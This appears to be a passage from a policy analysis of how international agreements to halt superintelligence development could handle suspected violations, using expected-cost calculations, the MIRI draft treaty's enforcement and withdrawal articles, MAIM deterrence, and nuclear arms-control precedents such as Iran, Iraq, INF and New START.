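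These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that the response works and that B does not retaliate. The result also depends heavily on L. If a government sets L at 10,000 units instead of 100, its threshold for an attack falls from 75 percent to about 3 percent, and even the better inspection would not protect B. As with shutdowns, governments that disagree about the danger of AI would disagree about the standard of proof, so they would struggle to negotiate a single percentage for a treaty. The percentage would also be hard to apply, because there is no neutral way to calculate A's initial suspicion.

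Verbal standards can still be more precise than "credible". In Syria, for example, investigators from the chemical weapons organisation needed "reasonable grounds to believe" that someone had carried out an attack before naming them. An AI agreement could set one standard for inspections, a higher one for rulings, and a higher one still for the use of force. It could also require the Council to publish its reasons, including which innocent explanations it had ruled out. States could still disagree, but others would be able to see what the disagreement was about.

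The drafts also have no finding between violation and compliance. Extra monitoring is a natural response to unresolved doubt, but under Article XI the Council can take that step only after determining that a violation occurred. That determination also lets the Council recommend Protective Action, so a cautious member might vote against it even if they wanted closer monitoring. A separate finding that a case was unresolved, which allowed more monitoring but no punishment, would suit B's site much better.

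### The presumption about motive

Protective Action requires credible evidence of activities "aimed at developing or deploying ASI". Because outsiders would find that aim nearly impossible to prove, both drafts lower the burden of proof on this one point and presume the aim whenever unauthorised AI development breaks the training limits.

There is a reasonable case for this presumption, because B could always claim that a huge secret training run was for medical research. Similarly, police enforcing a speed limit don't have to prove that a driver meant to hurt anybody.

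The presumption that a violator is trying to build superintelligence covers a very wide range of violations. MIRI's summary compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. If the duty to report runs above 10^22 FLOP counts as one of the "limits", a laboratory that ran 16 H100s for two weeks and forgot to report it would be presumed guilty of trying to build superintelligence. Neither draft gives the accused a way to rebut the presumption. The requirement that force be necessary and proportionate should prevent an attack on a university, but it would be safer to apply the presumption only to runs above 10^24 FLOP and let the accused rebut it.

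The presumption also gives A only limited help, because it applies to prohibited training, not to undeclared chips. If inspectors found 10,000 AI chips at B's site but no record of their use, A would still need separate evidence of training, or of an intention to build superintelligence, to meet the standard for Protective Action.

### A stronger authority

Other plans would give the decision to an institution more independent of the states it judges. *International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes audits of models, information security and company governance for development above a compute threshold. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Technical staff would then make the first decision, probably faster than a political council could. But these institutes are national bodies, so the network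 would need a rule for when an institute disagreed with the others about a company from its own country.

Hausenloy and colleagues propose a moratorium on advanced AI that would exempt a single project, MAGIC. Its researchers would have unusual expertise in what a dangerous project needs. But if MAGIC judged suspected violations, it would have a conflict of interest, because shutting down rivals would protect its monopoly. Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately left out the detailed rules for enforcing the moratorium, so they did not settle who would judge a disputed case.

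*A Narrow Path*, from ControlAI, separates these roles by proposing an international commission to oversee AI safety, a joint research laboratory and a tribunal to settle disputes. A tribunal would judge B's case better than a council of rivals, because B could answer the charges before people with no stake in the outcome. The tribunal would still need access to the site, and it could not force B to admit inspectors.

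Audits could narrow what a tribunal had to decide. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that limits on frontier AI development and deployment can take forms that outsiders can verify, report on and independently audit. An auditor can establish whether a developer kept to a specific limit and leave the consequences to governments. This division makes it easier to accept the facts while disputing the penalty, but it helps little when a site's owner denies that there is anything to audit.

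Somebody would also have to check the auditors. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, which recommends civil aviation as a model for governing AI, notes that leading AI companies have begun to give independent evaluators the same access as staff. Firms that want to sell AI audits are growing fast, but they want to audit against a globally recognised benchmark that does not yet exist. Without one, two competent auditors could examine the same laboratory and reach opposite conclusions.

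The book draft places several checks on its agency. The Council appoints the agency's head and can dismiss that person by a two-thirds majority, and the full membership elects ten of the Council's 15 members. The membership can also consider compliance cases, though the text provides for this only when the Council reports them. The draft creates no court, so B would have nowhere to appeal if a Council majority misread the evidence.

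B might not see the evidence against it. Scher and colleagues expect their technical body to rely mainly on member states for intelligence, because giving an international body its own intelligence service would be unprecedented. They also suggest that the body might adopt a rule common among intelligence services, under which the state that supplies information decides who else may see it. A could then provide most of the evidence and keep B from seeing it. Both drafts give B five days to answer a concern, but neither gives it a right to see the evidence behind that concern. An independent panel with security clearance could examine the evidence on B's behalf, though this would expose A's sources to a few more people.

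### Iran and the nuclear agency

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) looks for lessons in earlier agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological technology and on export controls, including cases where states broke the rules. The dispute between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency is especially relevant because the agency ruled against Iran without resolving the main suspicion.

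An Iranian opposition group revealed a secret enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002. The agency's 35-member Board of Governors first found Iran in breach of its obligations in September 2005, and the UN Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006. Russia and China voted for those sanctions, so the finding had consequences even though Iran rejected it. But the process took more than four years, and the 10,000 chips at B's site could finish a banned training run in days.

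In June 2025 the Board again found Iran in breach, partly because Iran had not credibly explained traces of uranium at undeclared places. The vote was 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, and Russia and China voted against. Iran called the decision political. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. Israel had been preparing its attack for months, so the vote did not cause it. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said that inspectors had found no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon.

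The IAEA Board ruled on whether Iran had cooperated and accounted for its nuclear material, which was much easier to establish than whether Iran was building a bomb. An AI council could likewise rule that a state had obstructed an inspection without deciding what was in the building. That ruling would be well founded, but governments could easily treat it as confirmation that the state was doing prohibited AI work there.

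Scher and colleagues write that their Executive Council "emulates" this Board, but its voting rules are very different. The Board can decide by majority, so Russian and Chinese opposition did not prevent the 2025 finding. Under the MIRI agreement's consensus rule, China's vote alone would have blocked it. The airstrikes did not depend on the finding, and Article XII of the agreement likewise lets a state use force before the Council has ruled.

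## Sanctions, sabotage and military force

The MIRI agreement and the book draft both deal with punishment in two articles, with almost identical wording in the two documents. Article XI lists what the Executive Council can do to a state it has found in violation. Article XII covers Protective Actions, the drastic steps that individual members may take to stop someone from building superintelligence.

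### The steps in Articles XI and XII

Once the Council determines that state B broke the agreement, it can require extra monitoring or restrictions on B's AI work, make B give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend that members take Protective Action. The Council has no troops or customs officers, so sanctions and Protective Action depend on governments that are willing to act. Scher and colleagues note that the Council could take its recommendations to the UN General Assembly and Security Council, as its counterpart under the chemical weapons treaty can.

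Under Article XII, any member may take Protective Action without the Council if it has credible evidence that a state or other actor, whether or not a member, is working towards superintelligence in violation of the agreement or is about to start. The action can be a cyberattack on AI development, the seizure of chips, or a military strike on hardware and the facilities that directly support it. It must be necessary and proportionate, and members should treat it as a last resort, after approaches such as trade or financial sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. Members may skip those approaches in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", a phrase that neither draft defines.

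In a post about countries that stay outside the agreement, the MIRI Technical Governance Team describes escalating gradually from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling hardware. But Article XII doesn't rank the kinds of Protective Action, so a member could begin with a missile strike.

| Response | Who decides | What must come first |
|---|---|---|
| Extra monitoring or restrictions | Executive Council | A finding that B broke the agreement |
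| Surrender of AI hardware | Executive Council | The same finding |
| Official call for sanctions | Executive Council | The same finding |
| A state's own sanctions or visa bans | That state | No condition in the drafts |
| Appeal to the UN Security Council | Any member | No condition in the drafts |
| Protective Action | Any member | Credible evidence of work towards superintelligence; other approaches, except in emergencies |

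The Council needs a collective ruling before it can order extra monitoring, but a single government can bomb a data centre on its own judgement. If states will defend themselves regardless, as Scher and colleagues argue, the choice is whether the agreement should mention force. Similar agreements usually leave the threat of force unstated. Scher and colleagues include it because they regard deterrence as central to their agreement, and because writing it down also lets them specify when force is unacceptable.

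### The restraints on force

A member that takes Protective Action must publish a statement, at once or as soon as security permits, that explains the purpose, identifies the activities and assets under attack, and sets the conditions for stopping. The attacker must limit harm to civilians where practical and may not use the action as a pretext for regime change or seizing territory. It must stop if monitors certify that the dangerous work has ceased, if the target state verifiably gives up or destroys the chips, or if the attacker itself concludes that the threat has abated. Monitors would need access to the attacked site, which the target state would have little reason to grant, so the operation might end only when the attacker decides that the threat has abated.

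Like the other members, B also agrees not to regard "measured" Protective Actions as provocative or answer them with reprisals or sanctions. But this promise covers only actions that meet the article's requirements, and the Council only reviews afterwards whether an action met them. B's generals would have to decide within hours whether the strike on their base had been measured. If B's government thought it had kept the agreement, it would probably conclude that the strike had not been measured.

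If the review finds that an action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, the Council can use its Article XI powers against the attacker. Neither draft specifies whether the review should judge the action by what the attacker knew at the time or by what turned out to be true. Suppose state A bombs state B's site and the ruins contain only radar equipment. A could argue that its evidence had been credible, while B could argue that the strike was unnecessary because there was nothing to stop. Neither draft provides for compensation.

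The legal basis is also doubtful. Both drafts appeal to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and a training run is hardly one. Koplow (2016), in *Enforcing Nuclear Disarmament*, explains the further problem of *jus cogens*, the small set of international rules that states cannot set aside by agreement. Lawyers generally accept that the Charter's ban on the use of force is one of these rules, and a treaty clause that conflicts with such a rule is void. A could answer that B consented to Protective Actions when it joined. Even if a court accepted this argument, it would not cover attacks on countries that never joined, which Article XII also allows.

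### The suspected site

A's suspicion of B's 14-megawatt site is 26 percent after a suspicious power signal and an inspection that found nothing. The Council could hardly determine from that evidence that B broke the agreement, so it could not use any of its Article XI measures. Ordering B to surrender hardware would be pointless anyway, because nobody has seen any hardware to surrender.

A could impose sanctions of its own. These are easier to undo than an attack, but they can take years to work. In 2015, more than eight years after the first UN sanctions, Iran accepted the limits that led to most of them being lifted. Sanctions also need a condition that the target can meet. A would therefore do better to punish B's refusal of access than the suspected violation, because an innocent B can open a hall that it kept closed during the inspection but cannot surrender a cluster it does not have.

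An appeal to the Security Council would put the case before more governments, though a veto could block any measure.

A's remaining option is Protective Action, but A has no evidence of a training run, so it cannot rely on the drafts' presumption that unauthorised training aims at superintelligence. It might still claim that the situation is time-sensitive, but whether it is depends on what A fears. The suspected cluster could finish a banned run in about three days, too fast for sanctions and perhaps for a strike. But a run on the scale of the largest models of 2025 would take it about four years. A secret improvement in training methods could shorten this, but A would probably still have time for more inspections. If the danger comes from models of that scale or larger, the emergency exception should not apply to a site of this size.

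### When force would pay

A rough calculation shows how much suspicion would justify an attack. Let p be A's suspicion, L the loss if a real project runs to completion, and s the chance that an attack stops a real project. C is the cost of attacking, which people bear whether or not B is cheating. Doing nothing has an expected cost of pL. Attacking costs C, and leaves an expected loss of p(1 − s)L from projects that survive. The attack has the lower expected cost when

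C + p(1 − s)L < pL, or equivalently p > C/(sL)

The formula used earlier for shutdowns and rulings, C/(C + L), assumes that a response always works and does harm only if the target is innocent. Neither assumption holds for an airstrike. A strike could fail if B has copies of its model or more chips elsewhere, and a war between A and B would kill people even if B were guilty.

Suppose s is one half. If L is 100 times C, force is worthwhile once suspicion exceeds 2 percent. That threshold rises to 50 percent if L is only 4 times C. At A's suspicion level of 26 percent, force is worthwhile if L is more than about 7.7 times C.

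The drafters clearly think that L is much larger than that. A note in the draft that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls a single superintelligence built by a non-member comparable in danger to "a mass thermonuclear exchange" and adds that states must treat it accordingly. If L is that large and an airstrike is a limited operation, 26 percent is far more suspicion than A needs to justify one. Even the 8 percent left by a much better inspection would be enough. The drafters' view of the stakes therefore favours force on weak evidence, although they tell members to hold back. The proportionality requirement does little to resolve this conflict, because almost any strike is small compared with human extinction.

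The requirement of necessity limits attacks more. In the earlier example, 122 sites had the power signal and passed the first inspection, and 32 of them held a real cluster. If the states concerned attacked all 122, they would stop 16 projects and hit 90 innocent sites. A second, independent inspection of the same quality would expose about 19 of the 32 clusters without an attack. Exposing a cluster does not stop it, but it would replace a 26 percent suspicion with proof. An attack is hard to call necessary while another useful inspection is possible. A has a stronger case if B refuses a second inspection, or if the second team would see only the same open halls.

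The drafters' argument also looks weaker once C includes everything an attack could set off. L needs adjusting too, since B's cluster threatens humanity only if it leads to superintelligence. Let q be the chance that it would do so and cause extinction. Extinction counts as 8 billion deaths, p stays at 26 percent, and s stays at one half. The table adds further invented costs one at a time.

| What the cost of attacking includes | Expected deaths | Force pays if q exceeds |
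|---|---|---|
| A conventional war | 1 million | 0.1% |
| Also a 5% chance of a nuclear war that kills 1 billion | 51 million | 5% |
| Also a 1% rise in the risk of extinction because the agreement collapses | 131 million | 13% |

The collapse of the agreement matters most for the argument. If a small chance of extinction can justify an attack, then a small chance that the attack restarts the race to superintelligence must count just as heavily against it. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, states that have their own hardware and are unsure whether anyone can stop an illicit project may abandon the agreement and join the race. A strike that only partly succeeded could leave many governments in that position, and B might begin the project it had been falsely accused of.

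None of this rules out force. If inspectors had found the cluster and B was openly training a much larger model, p would be close to 1 and q might be well above 13 percent. The calculation would then favour an attack even at the highest cost in the table.

### What force achieved in Iraq and Iran

Scher and colleagues cite attacks on Iraq and Iran as precedents for Protective Actions. They do not discuss what inspectors could verify after such attacks, and the record on that is discouraging.

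In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, after the UN's weapons inspectors reported that it was not cooperating. The inspectors left just before the bombing, and Iraq did not let UN weapons inspectors resume work for almost four years. During that time foreign governments had much less information and still suspected that Iraq had banned weapons. When inspections resumed in November 2002, the teams found no stockpiles of banned weapons, but a US-led coalition invaded in March 2003 anyway. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. More than 100,000 people died in the war and its aftermath. In the formula's terms, the coalition acted on a p that was far too high and incurred a very large C to stop projects that mostly did not exist.

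Sabotage did less damage to monitoring. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built, made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant spin until they broke. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 machines around the start of 2010. Iran did not expel the international inspectors, whose cameras recorded workers removing the broken machines. Iran replaced the machines and its output of enriched uranium continued to rise, so the delay was short. The worm also spread to many thousands of computers elsewhere.

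The strikes of June 2025 did far more physical damage, but American estimates of the delay to Iran's programme ranged from a few months to two years. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and some at an American base in Qatar, and the fighting ended after twelve days. Before the attack, the International Atomic Energy Agency had estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. In July Iran suspended cooperation, and the agency withdrew its inspectors. Some returned later in the summer, but not to the bombed enrichment sites. In November 2025 the agency reported that it had been unable to verify the stockpile for five months.

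The strikes therefore destroyed equipment while making the remaining material harder to track. The same could easily happen at B's site. A might destroy 10,000 chips but lose the ability to track any others and the chance to learn whether its suspicion was right. But if an agreement controlled every factory that could make the chips, they would be harder to replace than centrifuges, so an attack might cause a longer delay than it did in Iran.

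These cases also understate the danger of retaliation, because neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, while the United States and China both do.

### What a violator expects

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US arms control agency, argued in *After Detection – What?* (1961) that experts worried too much about catching violators and too little about what to do after catching them. A government considering cheating weighs both the chance of being caught and the likely response. If it expects only protests, even excellent monitoring will not deter it. Iklé concluded that states should not rely on an arms control agreement unless they are politically and militarily able to respond to a violation.

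Invented figures show how much deterrence depends on punishing the violations that monitors catch. If one agreement's monitors catch 90 percent of violations but governments punish only a tenth of those, a violator faces a 9 percent chance of punishment. If a second agreement's monitors catch only half but governments punish half of those, the chance is 25 percent, so the second agreement deters more despite its far worse monitoring.

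Governments can fail to respond even when a violation is public. In March 1935 Germany announced that it was rebuilding its army and air force, in breach of the Versailles treaty. Three months later Britain signed a naval agreement that allowed Germany a fleet 35 percent the size of Britain's. A government that wants to avoid a confrontation can do so much more easily when the evidence is unclear, and a careful violator can try to keep it unclear.

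Iklé's argument supports Scher and colleagues' decision to put the threat of force in writing, but it also exposes a weakness in their ladder. A strike on B's territory could lead to nuclear war, so B may doubt that A would order one on a 26 percent suspicion. The milder measures would be more credible, but the Council cannot use them without a finding. A modest penalty for blocking inspectors that took effect without proof of what was inside the building might deter B better than a threat of bombing.

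### Plans without a force clause

Miotti's 2023 compute-cap treaty sets out no escalating series of responses. It requires members to take "appropriate measures" to enforce it but lists no penalties and does not mention force. Reports of suspected developers go to the Security Council, which can order sanctions or authorise military action under the UN Charter. An attack the Council authorised would have a much firmer legal basis than one under Article XII, but a veto would probably protect the countries with the largest AI industries.

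*A Narrow Path* begins with rules that each country would apply at home. They include bans on AI systems that improve other AI systems or can escape their environments, and licences for large models. National regulators could enforce these rules against companies with ordinary legal penalties. If the plan's proposed tribunal ruled against B's own government, other states would have to enforce the ruling.

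*AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* proposes a middle course in which an international organisation would control pooled computing power and models, and could cut off access to stop dangerous work. States would keep graduated powers, from collective off-switches to unilateral intervention in extreme cases, partly so that the organisation could not become tyrannical. An off-switch would be easier to reverse than a missile strike but, like the licensing schemes described earlier, would not work on hidden chips made without one.

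### Deterrence by sabotage

Other strategists would rely on the threat of attack without waiting for a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call their proposal *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States have good reason to disable a rival's superintelligence project before it succeeds, because the rival could dominate them if it alone controlled a superintelligence, or destroy them if it lost control of one. If every government knows this, none will try to build one. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this situation, because AI projects are easy to sabotage.

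They describe their own escalation ladder, which starts with spying on developers. The next step is covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders tamper with data, models or chips so that training quietly goes wrong. The later steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then physical attacks, then wider hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI. They consider physical attacks "likely unnecessary" and want states to build up their cyber weapons to avoid resorting to physical attacks.

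Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the capabilities it would forbid and a treaty that nobody can verify would be ineffective. They add that states will break treaties that aren't backed by the threat of force. Scher and colleagues agree that this threat is necessary, and they include it in Article XII of their MIRI agreement. The two proposals differ on what should trigger the use of force. The MIRI agreement sets a limit in FLOP and requires credible evidence, while under MAIM a state can expect an attack if any one rival believes that its project poses an unacceptable risk.

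That is a weak safeguard for an innocent B. Sabotage that costs less than a strike is also worthwhile at lower levels of suspicion. Suppose a covert cyberattack costs a tenth as much as an airstrike and works 30 percent of the time, versus 50 percent for the airstrike. If L is four times the cost of the airstrike, the airstrike is worthwhile only above 50 percent suspicion, but the cyberattack is worthwhile above about 8 percent. At 26 percent, A would send hackers into B's military network. If the site was really a radar station, B might well take the intrusion for the start of a war.

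One objection to MAIM is that it needs the same information as a treaty. A has to know that a project exists, and whether it is dangerous, early enough to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, so they need not depend on spies. They also hope AI systems could examine a rival's code on site and report only whether the facility is creating a destabilising model, though they call this speculative. If this worked, it would also resolve many compliance doubts under a treaty, but without it MAIM leaves A with the same 26 percent.

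Secrecy creates another difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an act of sabotage and overreacts. Yet they also see an advantage in training runs often failing unpredictably, because this gives saboteurs cover. B could then blame A for an ordinary hardware fault and retaliate. They propose agreeing on the ladder in advance and putting data centres far from cities, which would limit the casualties from a mistake without making it less likely. Article XII goes further and requires a public statement as soon as security permits, though that would be hard to combine with covert sabotage.

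*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that mutual deterrence has some merit because it slows both states' AI development, whereas a race speeds it up. But it argues that this balance is unlikely to last. If AI improves surveillance and computer security, leading projects may become very hard to sabotage or hack. Deterrence would then depend on the threat of missile attack alone, which the paper argues would be dangerously unstable.

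Hendrycks and colleagues respond that states cannot realistically protect a project from every kind of attack. Above-ground data centres cannot currently survive hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build, could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and could still be sabotaged during construction or by insiders. This argument is persuasive for the largest projects, but it applies much less to a site like B's, because Hendrycks and colleagues also say that smaller underground facilities are much easier to engineer.

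They also recommend formal understandings not to fortify giant data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences so that both superpowers would remain vulnerable. Such an understanding would itself be an arms control agreement, and one state would need some way to check that the other had not started building underground.

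## Suspension, withdrawal and resumed development

If state A can neither prove its suspicion of state B nor justify an attack, it may consider leaving the agreement. Under Article XV of both the MIRI agreement and the book draft, the agreement has no end date, but a member may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the agreement have jeopardised its supreme interests. Arms control treaties have used this formula for decades. Each member judges for itself whether the events are serious enough, so A could cite the unexplained 14-megawatt site without having to persuade anyone else.

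Leaving takes 12 months, and A must give up far more than it would to leave an ordinary treaty. During that time, A must help monitors certify that it will be unable to train or run dangerous AI afterwards. It must hand over all its clusters above 16 H100-equivalents and its equipment for making advanced chips to an approved custodian outside its territory, or make them permanently inoperable. The book draft lists "every supercomputer" among its examples of such clusters, so A could also lose machines it uses for weather forecasting. After leaving, A could still face Protective Actions on the same evidence as a member.

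Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal terms they found in earlier treaties. They want barriers to exit because one country leaving to race towards superintelligence could lead others to follow. They also expect that others would have less reason to attack a country without chips. MIRI's summary accordingly lists "orderly withdrawal" among the agreement's alternatives to military conflict.

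The rule would be much easier to apply to a small country than to the United States or China. Under the MIRI agreement, the Executive Council must approve the custodian, and the two founders would probably both have to agree. If the United States gave notice of withdrawal, it would need China's consent to any arrangement that kept its chips working. If it kept them without that consent, China could hardly take them by force without risking a nuclear war.

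### Exit clauses compared

The 2023 compute-cap treaty has a milder withdrawal clause. It uses the same "supreme interests" formula, but a country that left would keep its chips and would only have to give six months' notice and a written statement of the extraordinary events. Miotti drew on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which also requires such a statement.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawal. He considers a case in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and begins to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members with a four-month notice period could leave in time to stay ahead. That period would be fairly short by past standards, since only 28 percent of the agreements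 in a set of 86 international agreements that Finke cites had shorter ones.

In Finke's scenario, others can see the construction, whereas B's suspected cluster may already be running. The last column of the table shows how much banned training the cluster could complete at 40 percent utilisation while A waited to leave.

| Plan | Notice | Written reasons | Leaver's large clusters | Runs of 10^24 FLOP by 10,000 hidden H100-equivalents |
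|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement and book draft | 12 months | Not required | Handed over or disabled | About 125 |
| 2023 compute-cap treaty | 6 months | Required | No rule | About 62 |
| Finke's proposal | 4 months | Not specified | No rule | About 42 |

If a year's work were combined into a single run, it would use about a quarter of the largest published compute estimate for any model as of September 2025. A long notice period is therefore less dangerous than one might think from the number of small runs, unless B has found much more efficient training methods.

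### Leave or stay

Lawful withdrawal from the MIRI agreement would leave A worse off than staying, however strongly it suspected B of cheating. If B were cheating, its secret project would continue whether A stayed or left. By leaving, A would lose its own chips, its right to request inspections and its access to the technical body's data. Under the book draft, other members could no longer freely sell A even ordinary advanced chips. A would escape duties such as the research restrictions, but other states could attack it if it then worked towards superintelligence.

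A's threat to withdraw lawfully is therefore not very credible, and B has little reason to open its site in response. Under Miotti's treaty, the same threat would be more credible because A could keep its chips and begin training after six months. Those terms also make it easier for a government that simply wants to resume development to use a compliance doubt as an excuse.

The more tempting course under the MIRI agreement would be to break it openly, keep the chips and start training. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders may have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of "nullifying the agreement and building ASI themselves". They do not say how leaders should make that choice, but a rough comparison is possible. Let p be A's suspicion, c the chance that a cheating B reaches superintelligence before anyone stops it, and a the chance that an open race ends in human extinction.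 If every covert superintelligence causes extinction, staying is safer when

p × c < a

After the power signal and the inspection that found nothing, p is 26 percent. If c is 10 percent, staying carries a 2.6 percent risk. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the risk of extinction from future AI at around 10 percent. If that is the risk of an open race, racing is almost four times as risky as staying. Breaking the agreement would be safer only if A believed that a cheating B had more than a 38 percent chance of success, which would be a high estimate for a cluster of only 10,000 chips.

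A government that put the risk from an open race at only 2 percent would reach the opposite conclusion. A government might also do so if it mainly feared that B would build a superintelligence and use it to dominate everyone else, since A could hope to prevent that by building one first. The drafters' argument for staying is therefore most persuasive to leaders who share their belief that nobody can yet build a superintelligence safely. Leaders who lose that belief may abandon the agreement even if they are no more suspicious of B than before.

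### What treaty law allows

A might prefer to suspend some of its obligations and resume them once B had cleared up the doubt. None of the three drafts lets a member do this. When a treaty has no such provision, states turn to the general law of treaties, most of which is in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The United States has never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law.

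Under Article 60, suspension can be justified by a *material breach*, which is either a rejection of the treaty without legal grounds or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. If one party to a two-party treaty commits such a breach, the other may suspend or end the treaty, in whole or in part. If the treaty has more parties, the innocent ones may do so by unanimous agreement. An innocent party may also suspend its own obligations without the others' agreement if the breach radically changes every party's position. Disarmament treaties are the standard example of this, and a ban on superintelligence would probably qualify too.

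All these rights require a breach, and a 26 percent suspicion does not establish one. If A could prove that a hidden cluster existed, it could suspend the agreement and keep its chips. Without that proof, A could still withdraw, but it would then have to give up its chips, so withdrawal is hardly a practical option.

A may be able to get around this if B refuses an inspection. Access to suspected sites is arguably essential to an agreement that depends on verification, so a clear refusal could itself be a material breach, even if the site contains nothing prohibited. This argument could work under the book draft, where a majority of the Council can order a visit. It would fail against a founder of the MIRI agreement, who could veto the inspection and so would never have to refuse one. Even with a good case, A would normally have to give notice and wait three months for objections. The convention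 shortens that wait only in cases of "special urgency".

Article 62 covers a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee it. Finke thinks the most likely example is a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of overtaking its members. Secret cheating by a member would rarely qualify, because the drafters foresaw it and designed the inspections to catch it.

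International law also permits *countermeasures*, in which a state responds to an unlawful act by temporarily withholding something it owes. They must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and they may not involve force. This is close to what A needs, but the right again depends on an actual breach. If B turns out to be innocent, A has broken the law.

### How states have left

When the United States left the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, it believed it had established a Russian violation, not just grounds for suspicion. In 2014 it had accused Russia of testing a cruise missile with a forbidden range. Russia denied this and made accusations of its own. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so the two sides argued over intelligence they could not fully publish. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's launch canister and gave the missile's range as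 480 kilometres, just under the 500-kilometre limit. American officials did not attend because nobody can measure a missile's range by looking at it.

In February 2019 the United States announced that Russia was in material breach, suspended its own obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia suspended its obligations too. The treaty ended on 2 August, and 16 days later the United States tested a ground-launched missile with a range the treaty had banned. Under a rule like Article XV, the United States would have had to give up its capacity to make such missiles while Russia kept the disputed missile, which no American government would have accepted. A note to Article XV in *If Anyone Builds It* cites this treaty as an example of an agreement of unlimited duration that became ineffective after a withdrawal.

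New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, shows what can happen when a state suspends a treaty without leaving it. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation and, according to Finke, alleged that the United States was not complying. The treaty had a clause for withdrawal but none for suspension, and the United States called the suspension legally invalid. Russia promised to respect the treaty's weapons limits but withheld the information others needed to check that it did.

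The United States responded by withholding data on its own forces and revoking the visas of Russian inspectors, countermeasures it described as proportionate and reversible. These steps left the treaty formally in force but reduced what each side knew about the other's forces. American officials later told Congress that they could not verify whether Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads throughout 2024, and that it might have slightly exceeded the limit for part of the year. Suspending verification may therefore turn a dispute about access into doubt about whether a party is keeping to the weapons limits. The treaty expired in February 2026.

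North Korea used a withdrawal clause to keep what it had built as a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It gave notice in March 1993, after the nuclear agency demanded a special inspection, but suspended its withdrawal one day before the three-month notice period ended. At the end of 2002 it expelled the agency's inspectors. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving immediately, arguing that only one day of the original notice period remained. Finke notes that many governments have never recognised this withdrawal as valid. North Korea then extracted plutonium from spent fuel that inspectors had kept under seal, and in 2006 it tested a bomb.

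Scher and colleagues cite North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a warning that sanctions may not stop a country determined to leave. A rule like theirs, which requires a departing country to give up its AI chips, would have addressed this problem if anyone had been able to enforce it. The rule makes sense for a country that, like North Korea, leaves to build what the treaty forbids, but much less sense for one that leaves because it thinks somebody else is building it. Article XV treats both the same way, perhaps because a government with the first motive would claim to have the second.

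A withdrawal rule like the one in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, would treat them more evenly. Under that treaty, one country's notice ended the limits for all members two years later. Japan gave notice in 1934, and every navy was free of the limits from the start of 1937. In an AI agreement, this rule would spare A from disarming alone, but it would also let any member free all the others to resume development.

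### A suspension clause

In the MIRI agreement and the book draft, the closest thing to a temporary measure is an emergency power held by the technical body's head. If waiting would create a security risk, the head may immediately change the training limits, the size of cluster that states must declare or the boundaries of banned research. The changes lapse after 30 days unless the Council approves them. They apply to every member, so after A's complaint the head could tighten the rules for everyone but not for B alone.

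Under the MIRI agreement, if A were the United States or China, it could also respond informally by having its inspectors withhold approval from all of B's training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP until B opened its site. This would be proportionate and easy to reverse, but A could also do it in a trade dispute.

A proper suspension clause would make the response available to every member and set limits on it. It might read:

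> If a concern about a site remains unresolved 14 days after a Party raised it, that Party may stop giving the other Party the benefits listed in the Annex for 60 days. This suspension does not require a finding of violation. It ends when inspectors have had the access they requested. The Party may renew it only on new evidence or a new refusal of access. The suspension does not relax any limit on training, research or chips.

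The last sentence matters most because if A suspended the training limit and trained a larger model, it would still have that model after the suspension ended. Data exchanges can resume, but the experience with New START is a reason to leave them out of the annex too. The commercial benefits of membership are better candidates for the annex. Both drafts presume that sales of AI chips between members will be approved, and A could suspend that presumption for sales to B. It could also withhold approval for B's medium-sized training runs or for new data centres.

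The suspension would end once B gave the inspectors the access they asked for, even if they learned little from it. Otherwise an innocent B could grant full access and still not satisfy A. The inspectors would have to certify that they had received this access, since B might keep one hall closed. An independent panel could hear complaints that A had asked for more access than it needed.

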